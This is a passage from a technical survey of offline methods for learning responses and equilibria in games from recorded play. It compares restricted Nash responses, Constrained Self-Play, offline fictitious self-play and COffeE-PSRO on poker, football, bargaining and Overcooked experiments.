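They tested this on a tiny version of Battleships with four cells and a one-cell ship. The opponent always shot at the top-left cell last, so the best response was to hide the ship there. The new method won every game, while an earlier method that looked one or two opponent moves ahead won 25%, no better than equilibrium play. In Leduc poker, the new method won 2.3 chips per hand instead of 1 from an opponent that never bet in the first round and always bet or called in the second. Against randomly generated opponents, the improvement was small, from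 2.48 to 2.54.

Milec and colleagues take the opponent model as given and use one $p$ for the whole game. That matters for an offline learner because late decisions usually have the fewest observations, so a method that relies more on the model there is also more affected by its errors. The small set of strategies is another weakness. In Leduc, with only two to choose from, the method couldn't produce an unexploitable strategy.

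### Checking a strategy before playing it

Choosing $p$ or $c(s)$ limits exploitability only indirectly. Li and Huang instead compute the exploitability of each finished strategy in the true game and reject any strategy above a limit the user sets. This calculation doesn't use the opponent model, so a bad model can reduce the learner's winnings but can't raise its expected loss, relative to the equilibrium value, above the limit.

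Their program groups similar decisions and compares the opponent's action frequencies with those of an equilibrium. It acts on a difference only when the confidence interval for the opponent's frequency lies clearly beyond the equilibrium frequency, and then assumes the smallest difference the interval allows. It tries restricted responses with different values of $p$ and plays only those that pass the check.

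Over 800 hands against each of 24 Leduc opponents, with a limit of 0.15 chips per hand, the program gained an average of 0.209 over equilibrium play. A best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent would have gained 1.169. A fixed $p$ of 0.5 gained 0.193 and also stayed under the limit, though without the guarantee that the check provides, so adjusting $p$ added little here. Li and Huang also ran 36,000 hands in three games against opponents designed to punish the program, and its expected loss never exceeded the calculated amount, apart from small numerical errors.

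The program could stay safe more easily than it could gather enough evidence to exploit an opponent. It needs around 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%, but 800 hands supply only tens of observations for each group of decisions. Of 12 opponents with many small weaknesses, it exploited one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, it gained nothing from three opponents whose blunders were worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a best response, because the situation in which they blundered came up too rarely.

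Li and Huang's program gathers data as it plays, but the same check works on a strategy computed from a fixed record. The check requires exact rules and a game small enough to search completely.

### Assuming the worst only off the record

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games*, study a learner that has a record of the other agent's play and can simulate the game, but can't practise against that agent. Their objective, *conservative offline adaptation*, has no $p$. Let $\mathcal C_D$ be the set of all policies that match the other agent's real policy wherever the record $D$ shows it. The learner solves

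$$\max_{\pi_i}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal C_D}\ u_i(\pi_i, \nu).$$

The real policy belongs to $\mathcal C_D$, so the learner's actual return can't be lower than this worst case.

Wu and colleagues first show why responding to a single model is risky. The model's *evaluation error* is the difference between a policy's reward against the real agent and its reward against the model. They prove that if the model is wrong in even one state that the learned policy and the real agent visit together, this error is nonzero for some reward function. They also prove that mistakes in other states have no effect, so a learner that always goes Left doesn't need an accurate model of play at Right.

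One way to avoid evaluation error is never to leave the recorded states. Wu and colleagues consider this too cautious, because the learner may do better outside the record even if the other agent does its worst there. They call such a move a *risk-free deviation*. Write $u_i^D$ for the reward earned before play first leaves the recorded states and $u_i^F$ for everything after that. The objective becomes

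$$\max_{\pi_i}\Big[u_i^D(\pi_i, \sigma_{-i}) + \min_{\nu \in \mathcal C_D} u_i^F(\pi_i, \nu)\Big].$$

Suppose a Left/Right record contains no visits to Right. The learner can guarantee 0.5 at Right by choosing $x$ or $y$ at random, but in the record Left then $a_1$ earns 0.6, so the learner stays Left. If the payoffs at Right were twice as large, the guarantee would be 1, and the learner should go Right even without evidence of how the other agent plays there.

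The definition of $\mathcal C_D$ treats the other agent's behaviour as known wherever it appears in the record, but the learner has to estimate that behaviour, possibly from a single observation. The objective then amounts to a data-biased response with full confidence after one visit, which is the 1-Step rule that overfitted in poker. It protects the learner where data is missing, but unrepresentative observations can still mislead it.

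### Constrained Self-Play

In large games, Wu and colleagues approximate the objective with an algorithm called *Constrained Self-Play*. It trains two neural networks together, one for the learner's policy and one for an assumed opponent:

1. The two networks play games against each other in the simulator.
2. The algorithm changes the learner's policy to increase its return.
3. The algorithm changes the assumed opponent to reduce the learner's return, with a penalty for giving low probability to the real agent's recorded actions.
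4. It repeats these steps until the policies settle.

Together the networks solve

$$\max_{\pi_i}\ \min_{\nu}\Big\{u_i(\pi_i,\nu) + \lambda\, \mathbb E_{(s,b)\sim D}\big[-\ln \nu(b \mid s)\big]\Big\}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the assumed opponent copy the record more closely. The penalty has no direct effect off the record, so the assumed opponent learns to be as harmful as it can there. The right $\lambda$ depends on the game. Wu and colleagues used values from 0.003 to 10.

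They also bound how far the learned policy's worst case can fall below the best possible. If the assumed opponent is within a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $\delta$ from the real agent in every recorded state, and $R$ is the largest possible size of the return, the shortfall is at most

$$R\sqrt{2\delta}\,\Big(1 + \frac{2\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound falls below a tenth of $R$ only if $\delta$ is about 0.0002 or less. With $\delta = 0.01$, it is 28 times $R$ and guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes that training has converged, so the evidence for the algorithm is mainly experimental.

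The simplest experiment is a maze race. The learner can run to goals worth 1, 16 or 256, and the other agent to goals worth 4 or 64. More valuable goals are further away. Whoever arrives first wins the value of the goal, and the other player loses the same amount.

In the record for the first maze, the learner always ran for 256, and the other agent always beat it to 64. The record therefore didn't include what the other agent would do if it saw the learner heading for 16, which was to run to 4. In the second maze, the other agent always ran to 64, and the record included cases where it did so while the learner headed for 16.

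| Method | First maze: return in training | First maze: real return | Second maze: real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to a cloned opponent | 16 | −4 | 16 |
| Self-play without the record | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Staying within the record | −64 | −64 | 16 |
| Constrained Self-Play | 1 | 1 | 16 |

In the first maze, the cloned opponent ran to 64 whatever the learner did, so 16 looked like an easy win. But the record contained no run to 16, so Constrained Self-Play made a risk-free deviation to the goal worth 1. In the second maze, the record contained evidence that 16 was safe, and the method used it with the same settings.

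Wu and colleagues then used Google Football, a simulated football game, with records of just five episodes. In each of four scenarios, they tested the trained policies against five separate opponents. Averaged over the opponents, the success rates were as follows, where success means scoring for an attacker and preventing a goal for a defender:

| Scenario | Constrained Self-Play | Best response to a clone | Self-play |
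|---|---|---|---|
| Three against one, defending | 61% | 40% | 30% |
| Three against one, attacking | 83% | 75% | 74% |
| Run, pass and shoot, defending | 59% | 47% | 46% |
| Counterattack, defending | 84% | 59% | 43% |

Constrained Self-Play had the highest rate against 17 of the 20 opponents and tied for the highest against another, though some margins of error are wide. On average, the best response to a clone did worse against the real opponent than in training, while Constrained Self-Play did better than in training because its assumed opponent was often stronger than the real one.

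In a simulated chase between predators and their prey, Constrained Self-Play also beat restricted Nash responses with $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8. Wu and colleagues didn't test it against data-biased responses, which would have been a closer comparison because they also rely on the model only where the data support it.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

In *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sun (2016) call it "excessively conservative" to assume that an opponent might play a perfect counter to the learner's strategy. They argue that a learner who is fairly confident in its model should instead prepare for small departures from it. They show that a small error in the opponent's estimated probabilities changes the learner's return only slightly. In the serving game, if B's true lean is within 5 percentage points of the estimated 70%, A's return is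 within 0.1 of the predicted 0.4.

This is a good argument where the dataset has many observations, but where it has none, nothing limits the model's error, and a prior belief about the opponent is only another kind of default. The objection therefore counts against using one low $p$ everywhere, but much less against a data-biased response, which already relies on the model where there are many observations.

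Wu and colleagues concede that preparing for the worst may be unnecessary because real participants aren't fully rational. But in their football experiments, the cautious method did better than trusting the clone, even though the opponents were fixed programs not designed to punish the learner. Caution helped there because the clone was wrong.

The worst-case assumption is harder to defend in cooperative games, where it means that a teammate will sabotage the team, at its own expense, as soon as play leaves the record. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that for most cooperative tasks, the best plan under this assumption may be to stay within the record. A learner that followed this plan would never find a better way to work together.

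One alternative is to minimize the learner's largest regret across all possible partners. Suppose a familiar plan earns 0.3, and an untried plan earns 1 if the partner cooperates and 0 if not. Maximizing the worst-case return means always choosing the familiar plan, which has a regret of 0.7 with a cooperative partner. Choosing the untried plan 70% of the time limits the regret to 0.21 with either partner.

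Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, compared the two goals using sets of partner policies instead of a record. Their first test was a three-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The learner trained for worst-case return faced only a partner who always defects, so it mostly defected and never learned how to treat a cooperator. Its largest regret was 9.0, compared with 3.8 for the learner that minimized regret. But with unseen variants of the training partners, the worst-case-return learner had the higher average score, 8.3 to 8.0.

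The second test was a cooking game in which two players make soup together. All the partners had learned to play the game, so none acted purely to sabotage it. With unseen partners, the learner trained for the worst-case return averaged 196 points, the one that minimized regret averaged 172, and the one trained on an even mix of partners averaged 151. Villin and colleagues note that minimizing regret also takes more computation, since it requires a best response to every partner. Their results suggest that training for the worst case can work well in cooperative games if the set of possible partners excludes absurd ones.

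Other researchers restrict the partners in different ways. *ROTATE* (2025) minimizes worst-case regret over competent teammates only. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains the learner with partners sampled from a generative model of human play instead of optimizing for the worst case. An offline learner could also restrict what its partner might do off the record by replacing $\mathcal C_D$ with the policies that both fit the data and make sense for a teammate. It would lose the guarantee that comes with $\mathcal C_D$ if the real teammate fell outside this smaller set, a possibility it can't rule out from the data.

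## Repeating the computation offline as the opponent changes

Algorithms that search for an equilibrium, such as PSRO and fictitious play, compute dozens of best responses, each to a new mixed strategy. With access to the game, they collect new data as the strategies change, but offline they have to compute every best response from the same dataset.

### Why each round moves further from the record

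Suppose a record contains 10,000 points between A and B, and a search keeps finding replies that the recorded players used only 10% of the time:

| Round | New reply | Recorded points that show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A serves short | 1,000 |
| 2 | B flicks the short serve | 100 |
| 3 | A blocks the flick | 10 |
| 4 | B smashes the block | 1 |

Errors also carry over from one round to the next. If the block only looks good because A was lucky in those ten points, then in round 4 B learns to counter a shot that A shouldn't be playing.

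A search can pass through poorly covered strategies even when the equilibrium has better coverage. In the serving game, A's forehand serve and B's forehand lean coincided on 3% of recorded points. In equilibrium they coincide on 25%, about 8 times as often as in the data. But individual best responses don't randomize, so at some stage the search may have to evaluate A always serving to the forehand while B always leans there. The two would then coincide on every point, about 33 times as often as in the data. Li and colleagues list the need to compute best responses repeatedly as one reason finding an equilibrium offline is harder than ordinary offline learning.

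### Searching inside a learned model

Li and colleagues' method, which they call *offline equilibrium finding*, trains one neural network model of the game and then runs PSRO inside it. PSRO starts each player with one random policy, then uses games simulated in the model to calculate the payoff of every combination of policies and to train each new best response.

After 40 rounds, two players have 41 policies each, which makes 1,681 combinations. The program can simulate each combination any number of times, but it never compares the results with the real game. It also doesn't penalize unfamiliar play, so a best response can exploit the model's errors.

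To compensate, Li and colleagues mix the resulting policy with a behaviour-cloned policy, which copies the recorded play. They try weights for the clone from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

They tested the method on records that combined expert games, played with an equilibrium strategy, and games of random play. In two-player Kuhn and Leduc poker, the results depended on the share of random games:

| | Mostly expert games | Mostly random games |
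|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | Close to equilibrium | Far from equilibrium |
| Policy from the learned model | Somewhat worse | Best |
| Best weight on the clone | High | Low |

More data made the model-based policy better but hardly changed the clone. The mixture did better than either policy alone in all their tests.

Random play works well in Kuhn poker partly because the game is so small. It has only 30 possible courses of play, counting the deal. Random players reach even the rarest about once in 48 games, so a record of 500 random games contains about ten examples of it. In a game with 20 decisions and three options at each, a particular course of play would occur about once in 3.5 billion random games.

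### Who chooses the mixing weight?

Li and colleagues chose the weight by measuring each mixture's exploitability in the real game. An offline learner can't do this because measuring exploitability requires finding a best response in that game.

The choice also explains part of the mixture's success. A weight of 0 gives the model-based policy and a weight of 1 gives the clone, so the best of the 11 mixtures can't do worse than either. Li and colleagues prove that their method can do at least as well as the recorded strategy, but the proof relies on being able to choose a weight of 1 when the clone is better.

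A badly chosen weight can raise regret above its level without the clone. Nguyen and Wellman tested five weights in their bargaining game, using a record of 1,000 random games. Regret, summed over both players, was 3.74 without the clone, 2.96 with a weight of 0.2 and 6.56 with a weight of 0.8.

Chen and colleagues object that choosing the weight this way breaks the rules of offline learning and makes it unclear whether a good result comes from the model or from the clone. They left the mixing out of their main comparison. In a separate test that allowed it, their method still came closer to equilibrium.

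### Reweighting the record for each new opponent

Chen and colleagues' *offline fictitious self-play* doesn't build a model of the game. It changes how much each recorded step counts, so that the record resembles play against the new opponent. The learner's own choices and the chance events keep the same probabilities, so only the other agent's choices affect the weight:

$$w = \prod_{k} \frac{\sigma_{-i}(b_k \mid h_k)}{\hat\beta_{-i}(b_k \mid h_k)}.$$

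The product has one factor for each decision the other agent makes before the learner's next turn. Each factor is the decision's probability under the new strategy divided by its probability under the recorded one. The learner can estimate the recorded strategy's probabilities by counting.

Suppose the recorded B leans to the backhand 70% of the time and the new B 40%. Points where B leaned to the backhand get a weight of 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57, and the others get 0.6/0.3 = 2. The estimated value of a forehand serve becomes 0.7 × 0.57 − 0.3 × 2 ≈ −0.2, which is correct for the new B.

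Each round then has three steps:

1. Reweight the record for each player, using the average of the other player's policies so far.
2. Apply an ordinary single-agent offline method to the reweighted record to get an approximate best response.
3. Add this response to the player's average policy.

The program needs the average only as a list of probabilities for the recorded actions, so it doesn't have to train another network for it. To play a real game, the player draws one of the saved policies at random. Reweighting takes about as long as learning.

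### Why the weights become unstable

The weights multiply over a game, so small changes in the opponent can leave little usable data. A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size* is the number of samples divided by the average squared weight. In the example above, this is 70% of the recorded sample size for a single serve. If B chooses each lean independently, it falls to $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%, for ten serves. A record of 10,000 ten-serve matches is then worth about 280 matches against the new B.

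Chen and colleagues reduce the resulting instability by drawing training steps with probability proportional to their weights. Multiplying each step's effect on training by its weight instead would let a few steps change the network enormously. But drawing the same few steps repeatedly adds no information about the new opponent. And if the recorded opponent never took some action, weighting can't supply the missing data on what happens when the new opponent takes it.

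The problem is milder in fictitious play because the opponent changes slowly. In round $k$, the new best response makes up only $1/k$ of the average policy, whereas PSRO can shift most of the weight to a new policy in a single round.

### One lucky game of rock-paper-scissors

Reweighting works well when the dataset covers every action. Chen and colleagues give an example in which both players choose rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. A player who clones this play loses an average of 0.4 per game to an opponent who always plays paper. A single-agent method learns to always play paper, which loses every game to an opponent who always plays scissors. Offline fictitious self-play continues past this first best response and approaches the equilibrium, in which each action is played a third of the time.

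In the version described earlier, player 2 also has a second kind of rock, Rock2. A learner without a penalty for rare actions played Rock2 every time because of a single recorded win over scissors.

More rounds of reweighting can't correct this error. If player 1 now plays scissors less often, the weight of the lucky game falls, but player 2 still values Rock2 at 1 because that game is the only result in the average. Player 1 can't learn to counter with paper either. Against an opponent who always plays Rock2, every other game has a weight of zero, and in the remaining game player 1 played scissors and lost, which is no evidence that paper would win.

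The versions that avoided the mistake used *conservative Q-learning*, a single-agent method that adds a charge to the training objective in each state:

$$\kappa\Big[\ln \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \sum_a \hat\beta(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big].$$

Here $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose player 2 gives all four actions the same value, and Rock2 makes up 0.1% of the dataset. A small increase in Rock2's value raises the first term by a quarter of the increase, but the second term by only a thousandth of it, so the penalty pushes Rock2's value down. For an action that makes up a quarter of the dataset, the two effects cancel. The penalty thus discourages high values for rare actions without estimating the uncertainty of each one.

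### Poker results and the limits of the observed game

Chen and colleagues tested their method on five records of Leduc poker, each with 10,000 games:

| Record | How they generated it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random play | Nearly full |
| Mix | Expert and random play in a 3:1 ratio | Nearly full |
| P20 | An even mixture of 20 policies from the expert strategy | Partial |
| P10 | The same with 10 policies | Partial |
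| P5 | The same with 5 policies | Partial |

Offline fictitious self-play, combined with each of three single-agent methods, had lower NashConv on these records than cloning or the learned-model method without mixing. With no penalty on rare actions, the method failed completely on P5, but a strong penalty did worse than a mild one.

The researchers also tried computing a near-equilibrium of only the part of the game that each record shows. This method used the game's real rules, so it had no estimation errors, but NashConv was still high on the records with partial coverage.

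Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can happen. If neither player chose scissors in the record, the observed game contains only rock and paper, and both players choose paper at equilibrium. In the real game, either player could then win every time by switching to scissors. Restricting the players to recorded actions makes their payoffs predictable, but it also removes the deviations that would reveal their weaknesses.

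Later experiments used more kinds of records and added two other games, a larger version of Kuhn poker and a board game called Oshi Zumo. Offline fictitious self-play again had the lowest NashConv in most cases. On expert records, it did about as well as cloning, which Chen and colleagues attribute to such records having too little variety to support much improvement.

### A test with a robot goalkeeper

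Chen and colleagues also applied their method to a physical game in which a robot arm tries to stop a person from throwing a ball into one of three baskets. The record had just 200 throws, of which 50 came from expert play, with a person controlling the robot remotely. In the other 150, the robot moved at random. After training, people made 20 throws at each basket, and the robot won the following shares:

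| Method | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all recorded play | 55% | 35% | 40% | 43% |
| Cloning only the successful play | 45% | 50% | 65% | 53% |
| Conservative Q-learning alone | 40% | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Offline fictitious self-play | 80% | 75% | 90% | 82% |

The lowest figure in each row matters most for a best response, because a thrower who knew the robot's weakness would aim at that basket. Against such a thrower, ordinary conservative Q-learning would stop 40% of throws and the self-play version would stop 75%.

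In the recorded play, 28% of throws missed the basket area and only 11% went to the middle basket. The thrower's policy learned through self-play misses 4% of the time and aims at the middle basket 22% of the time, so the robot trains against a better opponent than the recorded one. With 20 throws per basket, each percentage has a margin of error of about 20 points, but the difference at basket 1 is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

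### Penalizing uncertainty in every round

Nguyen and Wellman return to PSRO inside a learned model, but train each best response to avoid play that the model can't predict well. Their method, *COffeE-PSRO*, uses an ensemble of four networks and their disagreement $u(s,a)$ about rewards. Each new policy maximizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E_{\pi_i,\sigma_{-i}}\sum_t\big[\hat r_i(s_t,a_t) - \lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathbb E_{\pi_i,\,\text{random}}\sum_t \lambda u(s_t,a_t).$$

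The first part is the predicted return against the current mixture, minus a penalty for uncertainty during play. In the second part, the other player acts at random and only the uncertainty penalty counts. This favours policies for which the dataset also shows what happens when others deviate, which is evidence needed to show that policies form an equilibrium.

For instance, suppose two policies have these values in the model:

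| Policy | Predicted return | Total disagreement against the current mixture | Total disagreement against random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Y | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

With $\lambda = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, X scores 0.8 × (5.0 − 0.8) − 0.2 × 4 × 1.0 = 2.56, and Y scores 2.80. The learner chooses Y although X has the higher predicted return. COffeE-PSRO reduces $\alpha$ to zero over the first ten rounds, after which X would score 4.2 and Y 3.8. The second part therefore affects which policies the learner adds to the set in early rounds, and in later rounds the score depends only on the current mixture.

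Regret depends on the other player's best deviation. Random play is a rough substitute because it may almost never produce that deviation in a long game. A policy can therefore have low average uncertainty against random play even if the model has learned nothing about the one reply that beats it.

### A mixed strategy that limits possible regret

PSRO also has to decide how to mix the policies in each player's set. A common method, *replicator dynamics*, gradually raises the probability of policies that do better than the current mixture and lowers that of policies that do worse. Nguyen and Wellman's version, *robust replicator dynamics*, replaces the average predicted payoff with the highest prediction of any network, $\overline u_i$, and the lowest, $\underline u_i$. It changes the probability $\sigma_i^k$ of policy $k$ in proportion to

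$$\sigma_i^k\Big[\overline u_i(\pi_i^k,\sigma_{-i}) - \underline u_i(\sigma) - \Big(\max_{j \ne k}\overline u_i(\pi_i^j,\sigma_{-i}) - \underline u_i(\pi_i^k,\sigma_{-i})\Big)\Big].$$

The first two terms give the most the player might gain by switching from the current mixture to policy $k$. The terms in parentheses give the most the player might then regret not having chosen another policy.

This caution differs from valuing uncertain policies at their lowest predicted payoff. Suppose the networks predict a payoff between 5 and 6 for one policy and between 2 and 8 for another. Without the common term $\underline u_i(\sigma)$, the formula gives 6 + 5 − 8 = 3 for the first policy and 8 + 2 − 6 = 4 for the second. The formula therefore shifts probability toward the second, more uncertain policy, because a player who gave that policy no probability would have a large regret if it earned 8.

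The method has no proof of convergence, though ordinary replicator dynamics usually works well in practice. In the bargaining experiments, using the robust version during the search tended to lower regret even though it made the model's payoff estimates less accurate. The formula favors policies with high but uncertain payoffs, which may explain both effects.

### Results in the bargaining game

In Nguyen and Wellman's game, two players take turns proposing how to divide five to seven items. Each player has private values for the items, and both get nothing if they don't agree within ten turns. A player who gets every item typically scores roughly 17 points.

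The records contained either random play or play from a mixture of five equilibria that ordinary PSRO had found in the real game. Nguyen and Wellman ran each method ten times for 40 rounds. Average regret in the real game, summed over both players, was as follows:

| Record | COffeE-PSRO with the robust solver | Learned model, no penalty | Learned model mixed with a clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 equilibrium games | 2.02 | 2.38 | 2.82 |
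| 1,000 equilibrium games | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.92 |
| 2,000 equilibrium games | 0.88 | 1.40 | 1.92 |
| 500 random games | 4.23 | 5.09 | 3.85 |
| 1,000 random games | 2.40 | 3.74 | 2.96 |
| 2,000 random games | 1.66 | 3.28 | 2.83 |

COffeE-PSRO had the lowest average regret on every record except the one with 500 random games. There, mixing with a clone did slightly better, though the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Nguyen and Wellman suggest that so little data from such weak play isn't enough for the learner to identify where to be careful, so staying close to the recorded play works at least as well.

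The advantage doesn't come from the uncertainty penalty alone. With 2,000 equilibrium games, the robust solver without the penalty had a regret of 1.03, statistically indistinguishable from 0.88. Adding the penalty to the ordinary solver gave 1.64, worse than the ordinary solver alone. The penalty made a clearer difference with 2,000 random games, where it reduced the robust solver's regret from 2.24 to 1.66.

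Nguyen and Wellman also used the real game for tuning. They chose $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and a clone weight of 0.2 by measuring real regret on records of 1,000 random games, then kept these settings for the other records. This is a fairer test than choosing new settings for every record, but a learner with only one record and no access to the game couldn't tune this way. Fixing the clone weight also put the cloning method at a disadvantage on the equilibrium records, where a weight of 0 did better. Li and colleagues' original procedure could have selected that weight.

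### Moderate caution beats strong caution

With the robust solver and 1,000 random games, regret changed with the strength of the penalty as follows:

| Settings | Average regret |
|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$, $\alpha = 0$ | 3.25 |
| $\lambda = 2$, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 2.26 |
| $\lambda = 4$, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 2.12 |
| $\lambda = 6$, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 3.75 |

The strongest penalty did no better than no penalty. Stronger penalties made the model's payoff estimates more accurate because they kept the policies in familiar parts of the game, but Nguyen and Wellman conclude that too much caution stops the search from finding valuable strategies.

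An equilibrium search applies the penalty for unfamiliar actions to the opponent's best responses as well as the learner's, so the opponent also avoids unfamiliar replies. If one of those replies would exploit the learner, a strongly penalized search may never find it, and the final strategies will then look safer than they are.

The parameter $\alpha$ involves a similar trade-off. Higher values tended to slow early progress and temporarily increase regret, but sometimes led to better strategies in later rounds. It isn't clear whether the best settings would carry over to other games. The best $\lambda$, at least, depends on the scale of the rewards, because $\lambda$ converts disagreement into points.

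### Why copying several equilibria can fail

Cloning did poorly on the equilibrium records in the bargaining game, although the recorded players used strong strategies. One reason is that a mixture of equilibria may not be an equilibrium in a *general-sum* game, where one player's gain need not be the other's loss.

Suppose two players each demand part of 10 points. Each gets what they demanded if the demands total at most 10, and otherwise both get nothing. In one equilibrium, the first player demands 8 and the second demands 2. In another, the first player demands 2 and the second demands 8. If each equilibrium appears in half the recorded games, the demands always total 10 and each player earns an average of 5.

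Each player's clone demands 8 half the time and 2 half the time, but the two clones choose independently. In a quarter of games both demand 8 and get nothing, and in another quarter both demand 2 and leave 6 points unused. Each earns 3 on average. Either could earn 4 by always demanding 8, so NashConv is 2. A longer record wouldn't help, because the clones already match how often each player makes each demand and lack only the correlation between the players' demands.

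This problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games. There, any equilibrium strategy of one player is a best response to any equilibrium strategy of the other, so mixing several equilibria gives another equilibrium. So the success of cloning on expert poker games doesn't show that cloning will work in bargaining.

Even in zero-sum games, cloning can fail because equilibrium play leaves some states out of the record. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) tested this in small grid games, with records from either one equilibrium or a mixture of several. The mixture covered more states and led to lower exploitability, but in both cases the clones stayed a constant distance from equilibrium as the record grew. Methods that could query the experts about what they would do in other states kept improving.

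### Comparing methods across different tests

The published results don't settle which of the three systems is best. Li and colleagues report that their learned-model method works well on random Leduc games, whereas Chen and colleagues found that it did worse than reweighting even on nearly complete records. These findings are compatible because Li and colleagues compared different records, while Chen and colleagues compared different methods. Nguyen and Wellman didn't test offline fictitious self-play. Chen and colleagues designed that method for zero-sum games, and Nguyen and Wellman's bargaining game isn't zero-sum.

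*Constrained Exploitability Descent* also avoids building a model. It adapts an algorithm that reduces exploitability step by step, adding a policy constraint like those used in single-agent offline learning. In a single-agent problem, such a constraint can pull the learner away from a deterministic optimum. The paper reports that this does less harm in adversarial games, where the best strategy may be to randomize. The convergence proof assumes uniform coverage, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing data. The experiments included matrix games, a game in tree form and a simulated soccer game.

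According to Nguyen and Wellman, COP-SRO (Shao et al., 2025) starts from a different kind of record, the payoffs for selected combinations of complete policies. They say it fills in missing payoffs by assuming that the payoff table has a simple structure, and uses cautious value estimates to choose an equilibrium. It could suit a team that has kept the results of matches between known programs. With records of human play, the team would first have to work out which policy each player was using.

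## Testing a learned response and choosing what further play to record

Many of the methods above use measurements in the real game to choose some of their settings, such as the weight on a cloned policy. A learner that has only recorded play needs other ways to judge its policy. Several checks need no new play, but each misses some flaws.

### How much the policy relies on thin data

The simplest check simulates games between the learned policy and the estimated other agent, then counts how many include a step that the record rarely contains. For a threshold of $m$ observations, this share is

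$$W_m(\pi_i) = \Pr\big(N(s_t,a_t) < m \text{ at some step } t\big),$$

where the probability comes from the learned model. Take the sparse Left/Right record of 1,000 episodes, in which the only visit to Right ended with a lucky score of 1 for $y$. With $m = 10$, the check gives:

| Policy | Games with a rarely observed step | Value in the model | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, $a_1$ | 0% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
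| Right, $y$ | 100% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Right, $x$ | 100% | no data | 0.9 |

The check correctly warns against Right then $y$, which plain value iteration would choose. But it gives the same warning about Right then $x$, the real best response. A high share means that the policy's value is unknown, so the policy may still be good.

A low share can mislead too, because the learner computes it inside the model. Suppose B answers 1% of short serves with a surprise shot. A record of 100 short serves has a 37% chance of containing no such shot, in which case the model never predicts one. In a match with 40 short serves, A has a 33% chance of facing at least one.

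In a large game, the learner can average the disagreement between several networks instead of counting. Nguyen and Wellman used the real bargaining game to recompute the payoffs from each of their runs, and found that runs with more disagreement had larger payoff errors. But a policy can pass this check just by staying where the data are good.

### Splitting the record

Value iteration favours policies whose values happen to be overestimated, so the estimate used to select a policy is an unreliable measure of its real value. The learner can get a fairer estimate by splitting the record in half, computing a policy from one half and evaluating it in a model fitted to the other. It should keep each game entirely within one half, because the steps within a game depend on each other.

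For instance, if each half contains one try of each of the ten rarely tried actions described earlier, one of them may look perfect in the first half. In the second half, that action scores its true value of 0.1 on average. If $y$ was tried only once and happened to score well, the second model has no data on $y$, which is also a useful warning.

How the learner splits the record affects whether a test can reveal a change in B's play. In the earlier example of play pooled from two stages of training, B mostly leaned to the backhand at first and to the forehand later. A policy learned from the early games serves to the forehand, which earns 0.6 per serve in the early model and −0.6 in the late one. A random split would hide this shift because both halves would contain the same mixture of stages.

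The learner should compare the policy's value in the two models because prediction accuracy can be misleading. In Smith and Wellman's apple-picking game, one model predicted rewards with 73% accuracy by always predicting that nobody picked an apple. Another model, which predicted when players would pick apples, was only 50% accurate.

Splitting the record can't reveal errors that both halves share. If the whole record contains no plays of $x$, the two models may give $x$ nearly equal values that come entirely from a default.

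### Testing against a held-out opponent

A learned policy can also exploit quirks of the opponent model that the real opponent doesn't have. Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested for this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks work in the same kitchen for a shared score.

They recorded pairs of people playing together and kept 12 to 17 games for each of five kitchen layouts. They then randomly divided each layout's games into two groups and trained a behaviour clone on each group. The learner trained with the *training clone*, and the *test clone* stood in for an unfamiliar human partner. They also trained another learner directly with the test clone to see how much a perfect model of the partner would help.

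Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the test clone. The learner trained with the training clone did better with the test clone, and its performance was closer to the comparison learner's. The remaining gap is a rough measure of the performance lost because the partner model was imperfect.

The test also revealed a serious failure in a planning program that assumed its partner was the training clone. The program sometimes got stuck in loops with the test clone, although it did well when it had the right model of its partner.

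Carroll and colleagues then tested three types of agent with 60 people. The learner trained with a clone did best in three layouts and about as well as the better self-play method in the other two, so its advantage was smaller than in the simulated test. They suggest this is because people adapt to an odd partner, which the test clone can't do. In two layouts, the clones were also poor models of people.

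Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the training clone is probably closer to the test clone than to a real person. Both clones used the same hand-designed description of the game, and both took a random action after being stuck for three steps. The researchers had also removed very poor games from the data, so neither clone represented the weakest players. In situations that no recorded player reached, both clones were extrapolating, possibly in the same way.

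This design also assumes that the learner can simulate the real game. If it has to estimate the rules as well, it should fit a separate model of the rules to each group of games. Otherwise, an error in the shared model would affect both training and testing.

### What followed the Overcooked test

Researchers still use clones as test partners. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) repeated the two-clone design on new layouts, with 28 to 31 games for each. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested their agents with clones and with 73 people, and their new method had the highest average score with both. This agreement is encouraging, but it concerns only the top method, so it is weak evidence that clones rank methods correctly in general.

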